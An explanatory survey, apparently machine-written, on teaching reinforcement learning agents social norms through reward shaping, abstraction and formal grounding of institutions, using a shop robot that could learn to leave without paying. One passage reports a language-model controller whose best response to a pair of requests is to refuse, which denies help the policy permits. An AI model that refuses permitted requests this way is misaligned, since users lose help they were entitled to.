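# Learning normative behaviour through abstraction in reinforcement learning agents

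## Basic concepts of norms, rewards and abstraction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to behave. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes it as the problem facing an agent that must learn by trial and error in a changing environment. The designer supplies a number, the reward, and a procedure that adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more of it, rather than specifying what the agent should do in each situation. The reward usually describes only the task and leaves out the social, legal and ethical rules that people take for granted when doing the same task.

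Suppose someone sends a robot to a shop to fetch a battery and rewards it for coming out with one. The robot can move about, pick things up, open doors and pay by wireless transfer. The most rewarding behaviour it can learn is to take the battery and leave, because the reward does not depend on payment and going to the till makes the trip longer. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) use this scenario in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* to explain what their method should prevent. They do not report a robot that learned to steal.

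### Learning from reward

The standard model of the robot's problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the shop, a state records where the robot stands, what it holds and whether it has paid. An action is a step, a turn, a grasp or a transfer of money. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Payment can therefore affect the reward only if the state records it.

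A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that the robot collects from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The aim is to learn the policy with the highest expected return. Tomic and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. With that value, a reward of 1 for leaving with the battery, and invented distances, a robot that reaches the street after 20 steps gets a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If stopping at the till adds ten steps, the return drops to 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The optimal policy is therefore to steal, and better training would make the robot steal more reliably.

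To find a good policy, many methods estimate Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the Q-values of the best policy without knowing the transition probabilities. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and after each step it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

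Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and maxₐ′ gives the highest entry among the actions available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

The table starts at zero, and α is 0.5. The first time the robot steps out of the door with the battery, the entry for that step rises to 0.5. On the next visit, the entry for the step just before it rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25, although that step earned no reward. Over many visits, the value of the battery spreads backwards from the door to the shelf. The agent also has to try some actions at random, or it might never pick up the battery.

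Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes a list of numbers describing the state and computes Q-values or action probabilities, including for states the agent has never visited.

### Kinds of norm

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and the agent is able to violate it. The table lists the main kinds, along with constitutive norms, which work differently.

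| Kind | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Something ought to happen | Customers ought to pay at the till |
| Prohibition | Something ought not to happen | Customers ought not to open the packaging |
| Permission | Something may happen | Customers may pick up a drill to look at it |
| Conditional norm | A norm that applies only in some circumstances | A customer who takes goods ought to pay for them |
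| Contrary-to-duty obligation | An obligation that comes into force when another norm has been violated | A customer who has left without paying ought to come back and pay |
| Constitutive norm | One thing counts as another in a given context | A wireless transfer counts as paying |

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, prohibition and permission, writes O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted". A conditional obligation, "p is obligatory when q", is written O(p | q). In the traditional scheme, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), one of the three notions is enough to define the other two. Starting from obligation, p is forbidden if the agent is obliged not to do it, so F(p) means O(not p), and p is permitted if the agent has no obligation to avoid it.

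Permissions are harder to interpret when they serve as exceptions. Suppose customers ought to pay for what they take, but may take a free sample without paying. Alcaraz (2026), in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes two readings of this case. In the first, paying is still the ideal, so taking a sample without paying is a violation. In the second, the permission suspends the obligation, so there is no violation. A learner trained with penalties would behave differently under the two readings. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, adopt the second reading and consider no other kind of permission.

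Contrary-to-duty obligations have been harder for logicians to handle. They are difficult to do without because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, most people sometimes neglect their duties, and it still matters what they do next. Its example of a broken promise can be adapted to the shop as follows.

- The robot ought to pay.
- It ought to be that, if the robot pays, it does not come back to settle the bill.
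- If the robot does not pay, it ought to come back to settle the bill.
- The robot does not pay.

In Standard Deontic Logic, the most studied formal system, these four sentences contradict each other, although they look consistent. The first two together entail that the robot ought not to come back, the last two entail that it ought to, and an axiom of the system excludes conflicting obligations. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, such as separate operators for ideal and actual obligations, or obligations that hold at particular times.

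This difficulty also arises in practice for learning agents. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) acknowledges that its method may fail to capture contrary-to-duty obligations, and suggests penalties that grow with how much of the norm set the agent violates. If the robot in the shop incurs one fixed penalty for leaving without paying and nothing after that, it gains nothing by coming back to pay.

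The last row of the table is a constitutive norm, and the other rows are regulative norms. A constitutive norm is called a norm only by convention. It doesn't fit the definition above, because nobody can violate the rule that a wireless transfer counts as paying. The philosopher John Searle described constitutive rules as building institutional facts out of brute facts. In an example from Alcaraz, taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the manager of the store. The brute fact is that someone has left with an unpaid item. The constitutive norm makes this a theft, and a regulative norm forbids theft. A robot needs both kinds of norm because no sensor can detect theft directly.

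### Why a norm is not a hard constraint

A shop could fit a door that stays locked until the till registers a payment. This hard constraint would make it impossible to leave with a battery without paying. Most shops instead rely largely on a norm, so people can still leave without paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the difference in terms of inference. If something is necessary, it follows that it is true, but this does not follow if it is only obligatory. Neufeld and colleagues make the same distinction for learning agents when they write that norms define ideal rather than actual behaviour.

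The difference between a norm and a constraint matters once the robot has left the shop without paying for the battery. If "never leave with unpaid goods" is a condition that the whole visit must satisfy, the visit has already failed, and going back to the till satisfies the condition no better than driving away. A set of norms can still rank the two, because it can include a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been violated. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints because not every agent complies and the system has to deal with those that do not, for instance through sanctions. They also doubt that a constraint can express a permission, since a permission excludes no behaviour.

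### Labels and reward shaping

A robot's state may consist only of coordinates and sensor readings, while norms refer to things like payment. A labelling function connects the two by mapping each state or action to the basic propositions that are true of it, such as "has paid", "holds goods" or "is outside". A Markov decision process with such a function is called a labelled Markov decision process. If a state's labels include "holds goods" and "is outside" but not "has paid", a program can detect the norm violation without using the coordinates.

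Alcaraz attaches the labels to states, and notes that a program can compute them as the agent enters a state, which helps when there are too many states to list. Neufeld and colleagues attach them to state-action pairs, which suits norms about acts, such as the prohibition on opening packaging.

To make a detected violation change what the robot learns, many methods use reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties to those of the original task. Shaping can guide learning or change behaviour. Guidance helps when the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, so that the agent cannot easily tell which of them mattered. Tomic and colleagues cite work by Ng and others on a form of shaping that speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. A penalty for theft, by contrast, is meant to change the optimal policy in the shop.

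In the invented numbers above, the detour past the till multiplies the return by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If the robot receives the penalty as it walks out, stealing stops being optimal once the penalty exceeds about 0.096. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot still steals, and a longer walk to the till would raise the threshold.

Penalties have an uncomfortable feature, which is that the robot may violate a norm whenever the detour is long enough. A norm is soft in the sense that the robot is able to violate it, but a long detour does not make the violation permissible. Alcaraz makes a similar criticism of a framework he helped to develop, which turned ethical judgements into numbers that the agent could balance against success at its task. He finds this acceptable in ethical decision-making, where compromise is normal, but not for norms, where compliance is an obligation.

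### Abstracting the inputs and abstracting the norm

A state abstraction is a function that maps the states of an environment to a smaller set of abstract states, so that several original states are treated as one. *Learning Abstract World Model for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) specifies that the function is many-to-one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of mapping each room to a single abstract state. The agent then learns over rooms, without access to the exact positions inside them. A shop robot could likewise merge every position near the till into "at the till", but this is safe only if the merged states do not differ in something that matters, such as payment.

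Action abstraction can mean grouping actions or extending them over time. Grouping treats payment by cash, card or wireless transfer as the same abstract action, "pay". *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2021) represents this grouping as a second mapping, from concrete actions to abstract ones, which may depend on the state. When several concrete actions map to the same abstract action, the method must choose which one to carry out. Abstraction over time uses options, which are skills that run over many steps, such as "go to the till", and which the agent can choose as single actions. Grouping is closer to norms, because "a wireless transfer counts as paying" is a grouping of actions.

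Abstracting what the agent takes as input is different from stating the norm in abstract terms. In an example from Tomic and colleagues, the norm is that a buyer must get the goods, and it names no particular robot or object. A separate link, which they call a grounding, specifies that the buyer is a particular robot and the goods are the battery. Although the norm is fully abstract, the robot's inputs still describe the battery, the box and everything else on the shelves individually, so it learns to pick up the battery. If someone changes the grounding so that the goods are the box, the wording of the norm stays the same but the robot needs retraining.

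In principle, the network does not need retraining if its inputs are abstract too. It then receives readings about "the goods", such as their distance and whether the robot holds them. If the link is changed to point to the box, the box's readings go into the same inputs. A robot can also combine abstract states with a specific rule, for example by treating each room as one state while following a rule about one particular battery.

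The two kinds of abstraction may help each other. An agent whose inputs cover only the categories in its norms has fewer states to explore, and a norm written in terms of those categories can apply in any shop where someone can specify which objects are the goods and which place is the till.

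## When merging states hides a violation

A shop robot can safely treat all positions near the till as one state only if they do not differ in any way that matters. Research on abstraction in reinforcement learning has a precise definition of what matters, in which a difference between two states counts if it changes how much reward the agent can get. Norm learning adopted this definition, but it fits norms badly because the shop robot's task reward does not depend on payment.

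### What a state abstraction can preserve

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the known criteria for merging states of a Markov decision process into five types. They also summarise the types and their properties in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman). Each type requires merged states to agree on something, and the table lists the types from strictest to loosest. Planning here means computing a policy from a known model.

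| Merged states agree on | Policy from planning | Policy from Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal Q-values of every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, though the Q-values may not converge |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

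The strictest type is also known as bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as merging two states only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability. The exact states reached within a group may still differ.

Looser criteria for merging states give smaller problems. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the counter for a fixed penalty, or raise the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction that preserves all optimal Q-values drops the counter but keeps the colour, since the colour affects the penalty for an action that the agent should never take. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value also drops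 the colour. One that preserves only the best action drops Y as well, and planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

The last criterion fails because two states can have the same best action but different values. Once they are merged, an agent in an earlier state cannot reliably choose the better one to head for.

### How much approximate merging can cost

States rarely agree exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow merging when the optimal Q-values of the states differ by at most ε for every action. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rewards and transition probabilities of an abstract state are weighted averages over the original states, with any weights that sum to one. Abel and colleagues take the optimal policy for this smaller process, apply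 it in the original one, and prove that from any state it loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

of the expected return that the best policy would collect. The proof has three steps. Averaging can shift each Q-value by up to ε/(1 − γ), since an error of ε may recur, discounted, at every later step. The action that looks best can therefore be worse than the best one by twice that amount. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

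The bound is loose. When γ is 0.9, the bound is 200ε and the highest possible return is 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05. When γ is 0.99, ε has to be below 0.005. Abel and colleagues acknowledge in a 2017 revision that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible return.

### Payment at the till

The following example is invented. A robot stands at the till with a battery, and its state records whether it has paid. It can leave, which earns 1 and ends the visit, or it can pay, which takes one step and earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The optimal Q-values are:

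| Reward | State | Leave | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Unpaid | 1 | 0.9 |
| Task only | Paid | 1 | 0.9 |
| Task, with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving unpaid | Unpaid | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task, with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving unpaid | Paid | 1 | 0.9 |

The two states have identical Q-values under the task reward, so the robot loses no task reward when they are merged. The merge even satisfies bisimulation, because leaving has the same result in both states and paying keeps the robot within the merged group. An abstraction that preserves the whole model, in the technical sense, can therefore remove the information about whether the robot has paid.

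With the penalty, the robot should pay in one state and leave in the other, and none of the five criteria allows the merge any longer. But if the designer built the abstraction before adding the penalty, the two states stay merged. Under a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, the robot then either always leaves and violates the norm, or keeps paying forever because paying returns it to the same abstract state.

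A robot that plans on the merged state will leave without paying, because the averaged reward for leaving is between 0.5 and 1 and paying first only delays it. Learning from experience should produce the same behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) proves a convergence theorem for Q-learning that extends to merged states. In the limit, the learner solves a process built from averaged transition probabilities and rewards. A larger penalty doesn't fix this. If the two original states have equal weight, a penalty above 2 makes the averaged reward for leaving negative, and the robot switches from always stealing to never leaving the till.

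Randomising helps a little. If the robot leaves with probability p at every step, its expected return is highest, at about 0.67, when p is about 0.39. It then leaves without paying on about 39% of its visits. A robot that could tell the two states apart would get a return of 0.9 and never steal.

The bound for approximate abstraction does not rule out a violation here. The value of leaving differs by 0.5 between the two states, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is 100, ten times the highest possible return. Even a tight bound would limit only the robot's loss of return, and a violation affects the return only through its penalty.

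Reusing an abstraction carries the same risk. The algorithm of Walsh and colleagues solves several source tasks, finds which features of the state matter in each, and keeps a feature for new tasks if it mattered in any of them. If none of the source tasks penalised theft, the algorithm could discard payment. One source task in which the penalty changed the Q-values would be enough to keep it.

### What the abstraction has to keep

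A norm limits which histories an abstraction can merge, where a history is the sequence of states and actions so far. If two histories, h and h′, give the agent the same input, then for every possible continuation w, h followed by w should violate the norm exactly when h′ followed by w does.

The merged till fails this test because it combines histories with and without a payment, and leaving violates the norm only if the robot has not paid. Merging payment by cash with payment by card passes, because a constitutive norm counts both as paying. A single label "has paid" fails if the robot may have paid for something other than what it is carrying. Contrary-to-duty obligations also require the abstraction to preserve the fact that a violation took place, because a robot in the street that left without paying ought to come back.

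Many of these facts concern the past, so a camera image of a robot at the door may look the same whether or not the robot has paid. Tomic and colleagues define norms over whole trajectories for a similar reason. Whether two acts comply with their norm "before" depends on the order in which they happen.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that an agent can lose reward by ignoring its history. Their agent must keep its expected future cost within a limit after every history it can reach. In their example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same later state. One action there has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has no reward or cost. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. An agent that looks only at its current state must always choose the action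 with no reward, so its return is 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward when the limit is 1, which gives it an expected return of γ/2.

In a shop, the two starts could be a robot that received a free sample and a robot that took the same item from the shelf. At the door, the robots differ only in their past. Gan and Mandal's limits are hard constraints, so their theorems do not transfer directly to norms with penalties, but the same information about the past is missing in both settings.

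An agent's memory can be small. Gan and Mandal's algorithm carries forward only two numbers, a target for future reward and one for future cost, instead of the full history. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard in their setting, so no efficient general method is known or expected. For norms, a small automaton that changes state when the robot pays can serve as the memory.

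Someone still has to check that an abstraction preserves the necessary information. For the task, this generally requires fully solving the original problem, as Ponnambalam (2023) points out in *Abstraction-Guided Modular Reinforcement Learning*. The condition on histories is easier to check in one respect, because it depends on what counts as a violation and what can happen next, and a designer can examine both without knowing the best policy.

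The condition also fits into existing theory if the designer changes what the theory treats as observable. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, study which properties, including safety conditions, carry over between a system and its abstraction. They require the abstract transitions to match the original ones, and every original state to have the same output as its abstract state. The two states at the till can still share an abstract state if the output is only the reward, but not if it includes the label "has paid", whatever penalty the designer later chooses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many abstractions do not meet these requirements.

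A designer could require only that merged states share at least one acceptable action. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, analyse this weaker requirement for a controller that tells a language model to assist with a request, ask for clarification or refuse, according to a written policy. Suppose one request calls for asking or assisting, another for asking or refusing, and another for refusing or assisting. Every pair has an acceptable response in common, but all three have none. Checking states two at a time would therefore allow all three to be merged, even though any response would then be wrong for one of them. The condition on histories avoids this problem, because two histories that each agree with a third about every continuation also agree with each other.

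It is unclear how often such three-way conflicts arise in practice. Li and Shen produced one in a controlled example, but the one they found by searching natural-language data did not replicate.

Li and Shen's measurements of missing information are more solid. They compare the lowest loss any controller could achieve with full information to the lowest loss any controller could achieve from the actual input. More training cannot close this gap. The gap between 0.67 and 0.9 at the till is of the same kind. Li and Shen gave a controller the text of the policy and two on/off features from inside SmolLM2, a small language model. Two people rated the model's responses, and the gap was between 0.03 and 0.12 on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

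Both features were off in one pair of requests. One request was legitimate and included an accessible meeting and a referral, while the other was for fabricated documents. The best single response to both was to refuse, which denies help that the policy permits. Li and Shen chose this pair afterwards as an illustration. Using only two on/off features also severely restricts the input, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about controllers with richer inputs.

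### Violations inside an option

Tomic and colleagues say that researchers usually study state abstraction and action abstraction separately. When an agent must follow norms, a safe state abstraction is not enough if each of its actions is a long stretch of behaviour.

Sutton, Precup and Singh set out the standard treatment of such actions, the options framework, in 1999. An option has three parts, which Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, define as follows:

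- The initiation set determines where the agent may start the option. For "go to the till", this could be any position in the shop.
- The internal policy chooses the actions while the option runs, in this case steps and turns.
- The termination condition determines when the option stops, in this case on arrival at the till.

The agent can learn Q-values for options much as it does for single actions. If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the new estimate of its value is

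r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′)

where o′ ranges over the options available in s′. The k steps count as one decision, and what happened during them affects the estimate only through the rewards and the final state.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the robot has two options for getting a battery out of the shop. The careful option takes eight steps. The quick one takes five, because on the third step the robot tears the battery out of its packaging, which customers ought not to open. Both options end in the street with a reward of 1 on the last step. With a discount of 0.9, the quick option is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the careful one 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A penalty of 0.5 on the third step would lower the quick option to about 0.25, and the robot would choose the careful one. But the state does not record the packaging, so if the program checks for violations only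 where options begin and end, it never applies the penalty, and the robot chooses the quick option.

Checking every step corrects how the robot chooses between options but doesn't change the options themselves. If every available option involves a violation, the robot can only pick the one with the lowest penalty.

The internal policy may also lack the inputs it needs to comply. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* argues for ignoring irrelevant facts within a subtask. For example, someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen does not need to think about where their car is. By the same reasoning, payment is irrelevant to the subtask of walking from the till to the street, since the steps are the same either way. But payment is relevant to whether the robot should start walking, so the part of the agent that selects the option needs that information.

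Formal guarantees for options, like those for states, do not rule out violations. Cipollone and colleagues divide the original states into blocks, one for each abstract state, and use options that start in a block and stop when they leave it. If the abstract model contains a likely transition between two blocks, their theory requires an option that makes the same move with high probability and in few steps. They learn these options under constraints meant to secure the transitions, so an option could meet all the constraints even if the robot tears open packaging on the way.

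Stopping at the edge of a block could still be useful for norms, as long as the blocks separate states that differ in norm-relevant ways. If "sealed" and "opened" belong to different blocks, the quick option ends as soon as the packaging tears. That is too late to prevent the violation, but the robot is still in the shop when it makes its next decision, so it can comply with a contrary-to-duty obligation such as telling the cashier.

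## Abstract norms and their link to a robot's world, up to 2018

The norm is worded in general terms and doesn't specify packets or movements. To separate sealed goods from opened ones in the robot's world, a designer therefore has to decide which objects in the shop are goods and which movements open them.

### Counts-as rules and institutions

Constitutive norms connect abstract norms to a robot's world. Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, gives their typical form as "X counts as Y in C", and defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts. X is an object, a person or a state of affairs, Y is the status that people assign to it, and C is the context. The status lets X do something that its physical structure alone would not allow. For example, people can buy a battery with a banknote because they accept it as money.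 According to Searle, people usually assign a status to create deontic powers, such as rights and duties. The context limits where the status applies. In an example from Smit and Buekens (2023), a line counts as the goal line during a game of football.

Electronic payment is an awkward case because it is unclear what counts as money. Searle allows that money may be only a blip on a computer disk. Smith, in an exchange with him published as *The Construction of Social Reality*, objects that the blip seems to represent money rather than count as money, since nobody can buy anything with a blip. For a shop robot, the practical question is what has to happen before a transfer counts as paying, since the robot may send a request that never changes any record at the bank.

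Philosophers also disagree about whether constitutive rules are a separate kind of rule. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) rejects Hindriks and Guala's proposal to reduce them to regulative rules. In the shop, a reduction might replace "a wireless transfer counts as paying" and "buyers ought to pay" with the single rule "buyers ought to make a wireless transfer". A robot could follow this rule just as well, but the designer would have to rewrite it for a shop that only takes cash.

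Economists use the word "institution" for more than organisations with buildings. Tomic and colleagues quote Douglass North's definition, "the rules of the game in a society", and Elinor Ostrom's, which covers the prescriptions people use to organise repeated and structured interaction. *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies* (Wasik, Tomic and colleagues, 2018) counts family, language and education as institutions.

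Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact, had already tried to make norms usable by machines. Wasik and colleagues credit Grossi and Dignum with identifying the main obstacle, which is that people formulate norms so abstractly that they have no precise link to a computational model. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes some attempts to overcome it. Alvarez-Napagao, Aldewereld, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum translated the conditions of norms into if-then rules, which a program applied to track the state of each norm. Álvarez Napagao later translated norms into a planning language. His temporal logic could express the order of events but not how long they take.

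Other frameworks, such as ISLANDER and MOISE, separated roles from the agents that fill them. But agents in these frameworks cannot violate the norms, which makes the norms hard constraints in practice, as Tomic and colleagues point out in what appears to be an earlier version of their 2018 paper. Most frameworks also had no link to physical execution, which Tomic and colleagues set out to provide.

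### Institutions, domains and groundings

In their main example, a robot called Roby buys a battery from a clerk called Sally. The institution is a tuple

I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

For trading, the roles are Buyer and Seller. The actions are Pay, ReceiveGoods, ReceivePayment and GiveGoods. The artifacts, which are the objects that matter to the institution, are PayForm (a means of payment) and Goods.

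A norm has the form q(trp*), where q is a qualifier such as "must" or "before" and trp* stands for one or more triples. Each triple contains a role, an action, and an artifact or second role. "A buyer must pay" is written as must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)). Tomic and colleagues distinguish obligation norms, which require an action, from modal norms, which concern where, when or with what an agent performs an action. A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role, here exactly one buyer and one seller.

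None of this mentions Roby or the battery. They belong to the domain, a tuple D = ⟨A, O, B, F, R⟩ with five parts:

- A is the set of agents, here Roby and Sally.
- O is the set of physical objects, including the cash and the battery.
- B is the set of behaviours, including "give" and "take".
- F is the set of affordances, which specify who can do what with which object. One of them is (Roby, give, cash).
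- R is the set of state variables, such as active(give, Roby), which is true while Roby is giving something, and using(give, Roby), whose value is the object he is giving.

A state assigns a value to every variable in R. A trajectory is a pair (I, τ), where I is now a time interval and τ gives the state at each moment in it.

The grounding connects the two levels through three relations. The role grounding links Buyer to Roby and Seller to Sally. The action grounding links Pay and GiveGoods to "give", and ReceiveGoods and ReceivePayment to "take". The artifact grounding links PayForm to the cash and Goods to the battery. Only some of these pairs have to change for Sally to buy from Roby, or for the goods to be a motor instead of a battery.

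Tomic and colleagues present grounding as a version of Searle's principle, in which Roby's giving counts as paying in the trading institution. Their version is simpler because a designer supplies the pairs, whereas Searle's rules depend on collective acceptance. A pair also cannot include a condition, such as the exception for the store manager in Alcaraz's definition of stealing. Since "give" is linked to Pay whatever Roby gives, the norms have to specify that he gives cash.

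An admissible grounding respects the cardinality norm and ensures that, for each obligation norm, every agent in the role can perform at least one suitable behaviour with a suitable object. If Roby could pay only by wireless transfer, linking Pay to "give" and PayForm to the cash would not be admissible. Admissibility is necessary for compliance but not sufficient, since Roby may be able to hand over cash and still be too slow to meet a deadline.

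The two versions of the paper differ on whether an agent can have several roles. The apparently earlier version defines the role grounding as a function from agents to roles, so a clerk could not also be a customer. The other version drops this restriction.

### Norms as sets of trajectories

The meaning of a norm, written with double brackets, is the set of trajectories that comply with it. For "must", the definition is

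⟦must((role, act, art))⟧ = {(I, τ) | ∀a ∈ A_role ∃b ∈ B_act ∃t ∈ I : active(b, a) is true in τ(t)}

A_role contains the agents linked to the role, and B_act contains the behaviours linked to the action. The condition is that every agent in the role performs the action at least once. The artifact appears in the norm but not in the condition. The 2018 paper defines four qualifiers, and Tomic and colleagues changed some of them in 2019. In the table, "suitable" objects are those the grounding links to the artifact.

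| Qualifier | A trajectory complies if |
|---|---|
| must (2018) | Every agent in the role performs the action at least once |
| use (2018) | Whenever an agent in the role performs the action, it uses a suitable object |
| at (2018) | Whenever an agent in the role performs the action, it is at the position of a suitable object |
| before (2018) | Whenever the first and second actions both occur, the first is earlier |
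| must use (2019) | Every agent in the role performs the action with a suitable object at least once |
| must at (2019) | Every agent in the role performs the action at the position of a suitable object at least once |
| before (2019) | The 2018 condition holds, and both actions occur |

Conditions that begin with "whenever" hold automatically if what follows "whenever" never happens. A robot that takes a battery and never pays therefore complies with "pay before receiving goods" in the 2018 sense. Only the separate "must" norm rules out this theft. In the 2019 sense, "before" requires both actions to occur.

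The 2018 "use" norm excludes every trajectory in which the buyer takes something other than the goods. The 2019 formula for "must use" lacks this restriction, so it is not simply a combination of "must" and "use". It requires only one correct act, and a robot that takes the battery and also a drill complies.

In 2019, Tomic and colleagues also gave each norm a second set of trajectories, those that violate it. The two sets cannot overlap. The norm state is "fulfilled" if the trajectory so far is in the first set, "violated" if it is in the second, and "neutral" otherwise. For most spatial norms, neutral and violated are equivalent, but the difference is useful for "before". A robot that has just entered the shop has done neither action, so it has neither fulfilled nor violated the norm. From 2019, they used changes between these states to compute rewards.

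A trajectory violates "before" if the second action occurs and the first never precedes it. In the 2019 shop, as in a supermarket, the buyer should get the goods before paying, while in 2018 the buyer pays first. Suppose the supermarket robot picks up a battery, pays, and then picks up a drill. The norm is fulfilled after the payment. The second pick-up no longer meets the condition for fulfilment because it follows a payment, but it doesn't meet the condition for violation either, because the first pick-up preceded that payment. The state therefore returns to neutral, although the robot holds an unpaid drill.

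A violation can disappear in the same way. If the robot pays before picking anything up, it violates the norm. If it then picks up the battery and pays again, the norm state becomes neutral and no longer shows that a violation occurred. A contrary-to-duty obligation would need a separate record of the violation.

A trajectory adheres to an institution if it complies with every norm:

(I, τ) ∈ ⟦norm⟧ for every norm in Norms

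In the 2019 version, this means that a trajectory must fulfil every norm, so a single neutral norm prevents adherence. Adherence has no degrees, so breaking one norm out of nine counts the same as breaking all nine.

### Checking two trades

The 2018 paper compares two trajectories of four moments each. Nothing happens at moment 1. Roby holds out the cash at moment 2, and Sally takes it at moment 3 while he is still giving it. The trajectories differ only at moment 4, when Sally gives Roby the battery in the first and gives him the cash back in the second. In both, Roby takes what she gives him. The table shows whether each trajectory complies with the nine norms.

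| Norm | Battery at moment 4 | Cash at moment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| N1: the buyer must pay | Holds: Roby gives at 2 and 3 | Holds: same acts |
| N2: the buyer must receive goods | Holds: Roby takes at 4 | Holds: Roby takes at 4, and "must" does not check the object |
| N3: the seller must receive payment | Holds: Sally takes at 3 | Holds: same act |
| N4: the seller must give goods | Holds: Sally gives at 4 | Holds: Sally gives at 4, and "must" does not check the object |
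| N5: the buyer uses the means of payment to pay | Holds: Roby gives only cash | Holds: Roby gives only cash |
| N6: the buyer receives only goods | Holds: Roby takes only the battery | Fails: Roby takes cash |
| N7: the seller receives only the means of payment | Holds: Sally takes only cash | Holds: Sally takes only cash |
| N8: the seller gives only goods | Holds: Sally gives only the battery | Fails: Sally gives cash |
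| N9: the buyer pays before receiving goods | Holds: giving ends at 3, taking starts at 4 | Holds: same times |

Only the first trajectory adheres to the institution. Tomic and colleagues name only N8 as the norm the second breaks, but by their definitions it also breaks N6.

The same definitions exclude some ordinary trades. If Roby pays with a large note and Sally gives him the battery and some change, N8 fails because she has given something other than goods. If Roby buys a second battery within the same interval, N9 fails because his second payment comes after he took the first battery. A designer could avoid both problems by adding a separate behaviour for giving change and checking one purchase at a time, but would first have to notice them, and neither is apparent from the wording "the buyer pays before receiving goods".

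All these definitions depend on whether a behaviour is active, not whether it succeeds. Suppose the robot starts a wireless transfer, the connection drops, and the robot takes the battery anyway. The paying behaviour was active before the taking behaviour, so "must pay" and "pay before receiving goods" both hold, even though the shop has received nothing. Tomic and colleagues mention in 2019 that a state variable for successful execution can replace activation in more demanding cases. "Must pay" would then not hold until a transfer goes through.

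Counting only successful actions makes prohibitions more lenient. A robot that tries and fails to tear open a packet violates the prohibition only if activation counts. A designer may therefore want to count success for obligations and activation for at least some prohibitions. In the trade between Roby and Sally, N3 gives some protection against failed payments because Sally must also take the money. The 2019 shop lacks this check because it has no seller role.

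### Verification and planning without learning

In 2018, Tomic and colleagues used the model to check and plan behaviour, without reinforcement learning. They translated both tasks into a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, their possible values, and constraints on which values can occur together.

The first version of the translation turns each state variable of the domain into one variable of the problem, whose value is the state variable's entire course over time. Each norm becomes a constraint. To verify a trajectory, a program adds constraints that fix every variable to its course in that trajectory. The problem then has a solution if and only if the trajectory adheres to the institution.

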